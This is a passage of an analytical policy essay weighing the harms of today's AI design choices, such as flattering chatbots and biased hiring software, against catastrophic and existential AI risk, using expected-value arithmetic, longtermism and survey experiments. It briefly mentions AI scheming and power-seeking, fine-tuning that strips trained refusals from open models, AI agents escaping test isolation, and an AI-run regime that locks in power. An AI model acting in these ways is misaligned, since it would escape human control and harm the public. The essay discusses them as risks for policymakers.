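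The argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through the connections and grows as failures worsen one another. At some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a public that no longer trusts its institutions will struggle to agree on a response to a blackout or mass unemployment.

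If this is right, some of the harms that people contrast with existential risk are part of it. That would strengthen the case for fixing current design problems, though not all equally, since Kasirzadeh notes that only some social harms have existential implications. A chatbot that destroys trust in election results plausibly makes a society less able to handle a crisis, but it is hard to see how a small gap in salary estimates would. The story is also a thought experiment, with no way to measure how close a society is to the threshold.

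*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that does not require a sudden collapse. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI replaces that work, people may lose influence over all three. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming against humans.

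The process could begin in ordinary conversations. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, deferring to a model becomes a problem when it gives the user a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically their own. If teams of people and AI systems with this problem were still more efficient than people working alone, competition would favour those teams, and important work would increasingly reflect values that people would not have expressed on their own.

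*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that helps one user while a bystander is present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and pursue the user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the simulated environments, compared with 27% when it tried to maximise the user's own power to act. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulations are far simpler than an economy, but they support the idea that disempowerment depends on what developers tell an assistant to aim for.

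Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, leaves out resistance. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and societies do little to prevent disaster. In practice, people who lose their jobs or autonomy organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers have more recently gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

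The objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, since Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI could contain a revolt. Whether it could may depend on what AI systems will refuse to do for the people who command them, which is the same design choice as in the story of the general.

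### Who could reverse it, how fast and at what cost

A policymaker cannot wait for researchers to settle all this, but can ask who could reverse a given default, how quickly, and what would be lost in doing so. The power to reverse it might lie with one company, a whole industry, a legislature or nobody. The time has to include how long it takes to notice the harm, and the losses have to include those of people who have come to depend on the default.

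The update that made GPT-4o more flattering was easy to reverse, because OpenAI could restore an earlier working version within days and without anyone else's agreement. Inspectors would have gained little by examining that update for months before release. A duty to monitor a model's behaviour after release and act on the findings would suit such a case better. The milder flattery that remains in most chatbots is harder to reverse. Each company could reduce it quickly, but would risk losing users to competitors that did not, so the change might require a rule for the whole industry. The effects on users are also slow to appear, which delays any response.

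Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is at the other extreme. The developer can later withdraw the download page or publish a safer version, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer also cannot rely on the refusals it trained into the model. Domingues and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning weakened such refusals. Attackers were already using cheap open models in the autumn of 2026. No amount of later spending would undo the release, although better defences could limit the damage.

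Releasing a model's weights is not always a mistake. Domingues and colleagues relied on open models for their experiments on emergent misalignment, and permanently releasing a weak model may do no harm. The test shows when scrutiny is useful, and how much is justified depends on how severe the harm could be. Scrutiny can prevent the release of a highly capable model's weights only if it happens before publication.

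## Comparing the two by expected harm, and the case for each ranking

After judging how severe a harm could be and how long it could last, a government still has to decide how to spend its next million pounds. To do that, it needs to compare measures as well as problems, because it can reduce AI risk only through specific measures, such as auditing hiring software, setting rules for how chatbots respond to people in distress, or funding a team to test frontier models before release.

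### Lives saved per pound

Let H be the expected harm over a stated period if the government does nothing, r the share of that harm a measure would remove, and C the measure's cost. The benefit per pound is

B = rH / C

Here r is a share between 0 and 1, whereas in the formula for current design it was the rate of harm per person. H can be in any unit, such as deaths or pounds, as long as both measures use the same one.

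A larger problem has a larger H, but the same money can do more good on a smaller problem if it removes a large enough share of that problem.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the same quantity into three parts. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability, which many writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort they put into it. Neglectedness depends on how little effort they put in now. If people already spend S on a problem, doubling S would remove a share t, and a small extra sum C removes a proportional share, then r = tC/S and

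B = H × t × (1/S)

The last term reflects diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, and 80,000 Hours thinks that each doubling of spending most likely buys about the same amount of progress. If so, an extra £1 million achieves about 100 times as much on a problem that gets £10 million a year as on an equally large and tractable one that gets £1 billion.

Low spending can also mean that a problem is very hard. Few institutes work on preventing ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but many scientists doubt that it can be prevented. *Against neglectedness* adds that favouring neglected problems fails where progress does little good until the work is complete. Isolating AI agents during a test may be such a case, since a single gap can let all of them out. The essay also argues that even a brief look at a problem is better evidence than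 the amount people spend on it.

The result also depends on how narrowly someone defines each problem. A carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, will usually look more promising than a broad one, such as global health. Comparing "hospital network security" with "algorithmic bias" therefore favors work on advanced AI, while comparing "biased hiring software" with "AI risk" favors work on today's systems. Comparing one specific measure with another avoids much of this distortion.

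### Two measures at the same price

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two measures cost £10 million each and run for five years. One requires a safer default in chatbots, which would prevent 30% of the 1,000 deaths a year that conversations with chatbots would otherwise lead to. The other pays for testing frontier models before release. Without testing, there is a 2% chance over the five years that a model causes a disaster that kills a million people, and testing would remove 5% of that risk.

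| Measure and assumption | Expected deaths without it (H) | Share removed (r) | Expected lives saved (rH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer default: 1,000 deaths a year | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 |
| Testing: 2% chance of a million deaths | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Testing: 3% chance of a million deaths | 30,000 | 5% | 1,500 |
| Testing: 2% chance of a million deaths and 0.1% chance of eight billion | 8,020,000 | 5% | 401,000 |

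If the chance of the disaster is 2%, its expected deaths are four times those from chatbots, but the safer default saves 50% more lives than testing for the same money. At 3% the two measures save equal numbers, and above that testing saves more. Two officials who put the chance at 2% and 4% would therefore rank the measures differently even if they agreed about everything else. At 2%, testing would also match the safer default if it removed 7.5% of the risk instead of 5%, and hardly anyone could say from evidence which of those figures is right.

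The last row adds a 0.1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, and assumes that testing removes 5% of this risk too. Testing then saves another 400,000 lives in expectation, which outweighs everything else in the table. Even a one in 800,000 chance of extinction would make testing as beneficial as the safer default.

The Delphi panel's definition of catastrophe covered financial and intangible harm as well as deaths, so its 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" is not the probability of a million deaths. Using that figure in place of the invented 2% would give 10,750 lives and appear to settle the comparison, but the same method would turn the panel's rating for unfair discrimination, which was at least 5% even with mitigation, into 50,000 or more expected deaths. The panel's estimates with mitigation also do not provide a value for r, since they did not concern any particular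 measure.

The evidence puts the probability of a disaster that kills a million people by 2030 somewhere above 0.01% and well below 20%. Testing would save 5 lives at the lower limit and 10,000 at the upper, while the safer default would save 1,500. The formula therefore cannot yet rank the two using real evidence, but it shows which numbers the ranking depends on.

### The case for fixing current design first

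Lazar and colleagues argue that governments can reduce the harms of existing systems now, without waiting for a scientific advance that nobody can predict. The formula gives no extra weight to certainty, so the certain loss of 5,000 lives counts the same as a 0.5% chance of losing a million. Evidence matters indirectly, through the estimate of how well a measure works. Most measures achieve less than their supporters expect, so 80,000 Hours starts by assuming that a measure isn't very effective and raises the estimate only as far as the evidence justifies. An official who does this will cut r sharply for a measure supported only by argument, and much less for one that has worked in a trial.

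The people harmed by the design of current systems can often be identified. A rejected applicant or the parents of a harmed teenager can complain, sue or take part in a study, which helps regulators find out where a system fails. That raises r and may lower C. Some people also think that someone a system is already wronging has a stronger claim to help than someone who faces a small risk. This argument gives some harms in H more weight than others, and it is more controversial because the people who died in a disaster would be just as identifiable afterwards.

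Feedback should also raise r over time. Researchers who audited the pymetrics hiring software could count the recommendations that Black and Asian applicants had missed, and the company could change its models and let them count again. A testing programme meant to prevent catastrophes cannot get this kind of feedback, because nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented.

Someone still has to collect that feedback. In December 2025, FRA, the European Union's fundamental rights agency, found that AI providers' measures against risks to rights were fragmented and of unproven effectiveness. Many providers relied on people to oversee their systems, even though overseers may trust the output too much or miss mistakes. The 30% in the invented example is therefore an optimistic figure for the safer default. A real measure might achieve that much or nothing, and a fairly cheap trial could test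 it.

H depends on how long the harmful default would otherwise have stayed in place. Changing it would save 6,000 lives if competition or habit would have kept it for 20 years instead of five, but only 300 if the developer was going to drop it next year anyway.

Fixing today's systems might also improve r for later measures. Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the AI it has. Their argument is persuasive for measures such as incident reporting and legal powers to inspect models, which help against both kinds of harm. It is less persuasive for skills, because an auditor who can find bias in hiring software has not learned to tell whether a model can break into a power grid.

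Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. Like Kasirzadeh, they think today's harms can lead to the largest ones, in their account because violations of human rights erode democracy. If that is right, part of the expected harm from catastrophe should be counted among the harms from the design of today's systems. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but neither they nor anyone else has estimated how often rights violations lead to collapse.

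One argument for this ranking has weakened since it was made. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, partly because AI progress seemed to have slowed. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Brookings also argued that resources are limited. That is still true, but it is a reason to choose carefully and doesn't favour either side.

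### The case for preparing for advanced capabilities first

The argument from scale is that H is so large that even a small r is worth a great deal. Shulman and Thornley make this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the method US agencies already use for road safety. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only events that kill at least five billion people. They judge that a programme costing less than $400 billion would cut the chance of such an event over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

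Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the programme would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. It is still worth $646 billion, and about 80% of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

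The calculation shows that a government can have good reason to prevent catastrophes even if it gives no weight to the distant future. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because biosecurity accounts for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in their itemised costs, and AI safety and governance for up to $10 billion. They do not estimate how much that $10 billion would achieve by itself. Under their other assumptions, it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

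*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person.

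In Jones's model, s is the share of GDP a country should spend on reducing the risk, and

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value, takes the risk as 1%, and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives the right amount to spend, about 1.8% of GDP. A fuller version of the model, in which effectiveness changes with spending, gives 15.8% under Jones's central assumptions. In most of the cases he examined, the right amount was at least 1% of GDP a year, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

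These enormous sums depend on a number that nobody has measured. Jones makes a strong case that H is large, but r is still a guess. He calls his value for effectiveness plausible without having data on how much safety spending reduces the risk of extinction. The optimal spending in his model is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

A measure that passes a cost-benefit test is also not necessarily the one to start with. At $7 million a life, a safer chatbot default that saved 1,500 people would be worth $10.5 billion, so it would easily pass at a cost of £10 million. A government that cannot afford all the measures that pass still has to compare their B.

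Irreversibility increases H by adding the losses from every later year in which nobody can repair the damage. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe "persistent states", conditions the world would be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the obvious example. Another is a dictatorship in which an AI police force prevents rebellion, an AI army will never join a coup, and the leader eventually hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Such a regime might kill few people, so a count of deaths would miss most of the harm. The argument applies to any harm that is hard to undo, including a locked-in default, but the most extreme examples come from advanced AI.

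Delaying either policy would mean fewer lives saved. If the government in the invented example waited two years, and the risks were spread evenly over the five, the safer default would save 600 fewer lives and testing 400 fewer. Urgency is therefore a reason to rank testing first only if waiting also lowers r for the years that remain. That could happen if a developer released a dangerous model's weights in the meantime, or if a hospital needed three years to rebuild its network and attackers would be able to break in after one.

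The last argument is that society may not be able to learn from its first failure. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices. A government can improve r by trial and error only if it survives the errors, and it would not survive extinction or a permanent seizure of power. The argument is weaker for a disaster that kills a million people, since the survivors would learn a great deal from it. People can also learn from smaller failures first, as they did from the two break-ins by AI agents in July 2026.

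The neglect of AI safety used to strengthen this case considerably. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill called the safety of superintelligent AI extremely neglected, and noted that the only major foundation focused on it was spending less than $30 million a year. They considered neglectedness crucial to their argument and were not sure the argument would hold if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on protecting the long-term future. Spending is far below that level, but governments now have testing institutes and AI companies have safety teams. An argument from neglectedness in 2026 needs a current figure for S.

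### When a tiny probability decides everything

In the invented example, the 0.1% chance of extinction accounts for more than 99% of the benefit of testing. A government that followed the formula would choose testing no matter what researchers discovered about chatbots.

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such results fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse, and that the same holds for good outcomes. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives the example of spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, when the same money could almost certainly help many people. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most serious objections to their view.

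Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, people should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. On a timid theory, people may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On any other theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

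A series of swaps illustrates the difficulty. The first replaces a policy that is certain to save ten lives with one that has a 99% chance of saving 100, and most people would accept it. Each later swap cuts the current probability by another 1% and multiplies the number of lives at stake by ten. Each looks as good as the last, but after 1,000 swaps the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000. Someone who rejects this final gamble must either refuse one of the swaps and explain why it was worse than the one before, or deny that a series of improvements makes the overall result better.

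Governments might instead treat every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million, as zero. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen argues that the case for prioritising the distant future survives such a rule. The rule also has a practical flaw, because its result depends on the period a government considers. A 0.1% chance over five years is above the cutoff, but it is only about one in 1.8 million on any particular day, so a government that assessed each day separately would ignore the danger for the whole five years.

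Governments already guard against much less likely disasters when they have good estimates of the risk. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on a survey of asteroids near the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of one in 150 million for the remaining chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next century. The risk of extinction from AI is harder to estimate because nobody can count the ways it might happen, as astronomers can count asteroids.

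So the objection works better against poorly supported probabilities than against small ones. An official who enters "0.1%" because zero seems too confident has not measured anything, and that guess should not determine a budget. The official can calculate the ranking with and without it. If testing comes first both times, the dispute about extinction doesn't affect the top priority. If testing comes first only when the guess is included, decision-makers should know that.

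### Counting people who have not been born

If only people alive today count, the most lives a disaster could take is about eight billion. Longtermism also counts future people, so the possible loss is far larger. In its strong form, the view is that the most important feature of many decisions is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10^24, mainly because there is a small chance that humanity settles other planets or that digital minds exist. They also consider a much lower estimate of 10^14, which assumes humanity stays on Earth.

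The testing programme in the invented example would lower the chance of extinction by 5% of 0.1%, or one in 20,000. Under the restricted estimate, that saves an expected five billion future lives. No plausible improvement to a chatbot's default could prevent as much expected harm unless it also affected the far future.

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the arithmetic without rejecting longtermists' moral assumptions. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same probability q of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

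V = v(1 − q) / q

The future is worth four centuries like this one if q is 20%, and 999 if q is 0.1%. People who believe the danger is very high should expect a short future, which makes averting the danger less valuable. In this model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whatever q is.

If later centuries are better than this one, reducing this century's risk is worth more, but its value becomes astronomical only when q, the continuing risk per century, is low. For example, if the value of a century grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the present century when q is 20%, and nearly 50,000 times when q is 0.2%.

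Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds similar problems in published estimates. One well-known calculation assumed a future of 10^16 lives and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them. But that risk is the total over the billion years that future lasts. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so achieving the apparently tiny cut would require a very large reduction in the risk per century.

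Another mistake is to ignore other dangers. People who survive a pandemic because of a biosecurity programme may still die in a nuclear war. In one model, a $250 billion programme originally saved a year of life for $31 to $1,600. When Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the Earth's capacity, when it might shrink.

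These corrections matter a great deal for longtermism but much less for this ranking. With ten billion lives a century and an extinction risk of 20% a century, the simple model reduces the benefit of the invented testing programme from five billion lives to 2.5 million, which is still more than 1,600 times the benefit of the safer default. Even if future people count for nothing, the benefit is still 401,000 lives, so the unproven 0.1% is enough to create the imbalance, and longtermism makes it more extreme.

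The main reply to Thorstad is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The future would then be long and valuable. AI could support this hypothesis if most of the danger comes before people learn to control it. *High risk, low reward* argues that the hypothesis is not well supported. Accepting it also requires confidence that no later technology will be as dangerous.

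Shulman and Thornley give a different reason for governments not to rely on longtermism. They argue that it would justify sacrifices that voters would not accept. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and they estimate that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermism would. A democratic government that takes this advice will give future people some weight, about as much as its voters do.

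### How many rejections equal a death?

The invented example measured both harms in deaths, which made the comparison unrealistically easy. Most measured harms of current design are not fatal. To compare the 11,513 recommendations that Black applicants missed at pymetrics with a small chance of a million deaths, someone has to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. Lost wages could provide a figure but would leave out the unfairness itself, since a rich applicant whom software rejects because of race is also wronged.

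Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that discrimination and human-rights harms are difficult to estimate clearly, even with qualitative scales. Müller and Spielkamp object more fundamentally that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, so no exchange rate would be correct. They also complain that expected-value calculations give some moral views less weight only because those views are hard to express in numbers. This complaint is fair, because in practice a harm without a number is usually counted as zero.

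A government can respond by treating some rights as limits on what it may trade. Every hiring system would have to comply with discrimination law, and the government would use B only to divide the remaining money. The law already works roughly like this, since an employer cannot excuse discrimination by pointing to lives it has saved elsewhere. But enforcement also costs money, and fully auditing every hiring system in the country might use up the whole budget, so the government would still have to decide how much checking is enough.

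Rights also matter on both sides of the comparison. People killed by a preventable cyberattack had a right to life, and a government that ignored clear warnings would have failed them too. Respect for rights therefore supports a minimum level of protection against both kinds of harm. Above that minimum, an official can score each measure separately on deaths, fairness and cost, then weight the scores. The weights would still be debatable, but voters could at least see them.

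### Working with numbers nobody trusts

Müller and Spielkamp share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about putting probabilities on unprecedented events. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision, particularly when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources. Ranking AI measures involves both comparing fields and allocating resources. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to highly uncertain decisions about safety.

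Part of the answer is to use the formula to find thresholds instead of totals. In the invented example, the ranking changes only at 3%, so an official need not know whether the chance of a disaster is 2.1% or 2.4%. If every credible estimate fell on the same side of 3%, the ranking would hold despite the uncertainty. A related method called robust decision making, common in planning for climate change, tests each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. An option that does reasonably well in most of those futures may be a better choice than the one with the highest expected value. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

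Another approach is to set a limit on tolerable risk, without asking whether the money spent meeting it would save more lives elsewhere, such as in a hospital. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In safety regulation generally, operators must reduce risks between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable. US aviation sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely.

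Setting limits on risk only partly avoids the ranking problem. Suppose a government applied the nuclear figures to each person's annual risk of dying from AI in the invented example. The 1,000 chatbot deaths a year among 500 million users give each user a risk of one in 500,000, which developers would have to reduce where practicable. A 2% chance over five years of a disaster that kills a million of the world's eight billion people gives each person an annual risk of one in two million, which would count as broadly acceptable. Few people would want a regulator to ignore such a disaster, so limits for AI would have to cover the number of people killed at once as well as the risk to each person. The 0.1% chance of extinction over the same five years gives each person an annual risk of one in 5,000, twice the level that is unacceptable for a nuclear plant.

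A limit also needs a fixed point of comparison. Frontier developers increasingly report how much risk a new model adds compared with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them can pass while the total risk keeps rising. Developers also tend to base their limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability and severity of harm. Capabilities are easier to test, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability limits leave out how and where people use a model, and are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights.

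A limit on tolerable risk still requires an estimate of probability, but a rough one is often enough, because the British limits are a factor of 100 apart. A legal limit can also let a regulator withhold approval until the developer provides the evidence, whereas a government that divides a budget by expected harm has to produce every estimate itself.

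## Checking whether concern for one takes attention from the other

A government can use a ranking by expected harm to divide money it has already set aside for AI. The distraction argument concerns an earlier stage, when people and legislators decide what to worry about. If talk of catastrophe made governments neglect biased hiring software or flattering chatbots, a programme to test frontier models would have a harmful side effect that the formula for benefit per pound leaves out, so the formula would overstate the programme's value.

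Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, recently made a mild version of the argument. According to Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mollick fears that if the panic about AI focuses on human extinction, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he has "1,000 other things" on his mind that are already going to happen. He wants policy to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he also mentions schools and health care.

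### The premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from versions in newspapers, journals and blogs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation. Companies frame public debate around future risks. Political leaders aim their legislation at future systems.
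2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take effort away from current harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies also still react to present failures. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That year, California's governor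 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The evidence from California is weaker now, because the state passed SB 53 a year later. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. For instance, removing bias and toxic language from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

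Mollick's version doesn't need any of the four effects, only that attention is limited, so more for one problem means less for another. But it also depends on the attention coming from AI's present harms and not from unrelated subjects. A story about extinction might instead displace one about interest rates, or make readers more curious about everything to do with AI.

Whether concern for one takes attention from the other is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between the public and institutions. Critics often add that AI companies promote fears of catastrophe on purpose, to avoid regulation. That is a separate claim, because the tactic could fail, and legislators could pay less attention to present harms without any company intending it.

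### Three experiments on public worry

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test of whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

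Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about AI's possible effects. The "capability" rating measured how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Study 3 included all three measures. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

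| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | P value, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
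| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the distraction argument were right, the numbers for immediate risks would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, including the only one that is statistically significant after adjustment. Reading about extinction may therefore have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

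The exception is the result on impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. Participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a larger change than any of the increases. Study 3 did not reproduce this fall and found a small rise instead. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 for that rise implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

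Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones and rated the two about equal in impact. Any shift of worry away from present harms would therefore have started from a high level of concern about them.

Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and longer exposure can change people's views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that this risk should be a global priority. People who attend such events are not typical voters, and the reported shifts concern existential risk, not present harms. Still, the event shows that an experiment with headlines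 may understate the effect of sustained persuasion.

Rating risks also doesn't force participants to choose between them. A participant can give both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a legislative committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject for its hearing. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, party leaders and donors, whose influence these experiments did not include. The studies are good evidence that a brief warning about catastrophe does not noticeably reduce ordinary people's concern about present harms, but they provide almost no evidence about how parliaments spend their time or how ministries spend their money.

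When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who had co-written a reply to the 2023 extinction statement, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had abandoned it more than a year earlier. He also no longer believed that the argument applied to advocacy groups, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

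### Money, staff and legislative time

Not everyone agrees with Narayanan about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, describes the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, and notes that the headline experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

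Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis that looked for signs of diversion in the months after the pause letter. It examined four main kinds of evidence, all of them weak:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But nobody knows what it would have contained if the extinction debate had never happened. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Organisers of an international summit have some reason to choose global dangers, so that is not clear evidence of diversion either.
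- **Searches.** When Google searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The calculation assumes that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, which is hard to believe of a period when new AI products were constantly in the news.
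- **Followers.** Prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. A public quarrel is a good way to gain followers, though, and having them is not the same as influencing a law.
- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so this was too early to show the effect of a debate that had flared up that spring.

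Recent funding figures are more informative. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* announced in October 2025 that ten American foundations would spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as work, democracy and education. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the first grants from the pooled fund, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour and government, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded.

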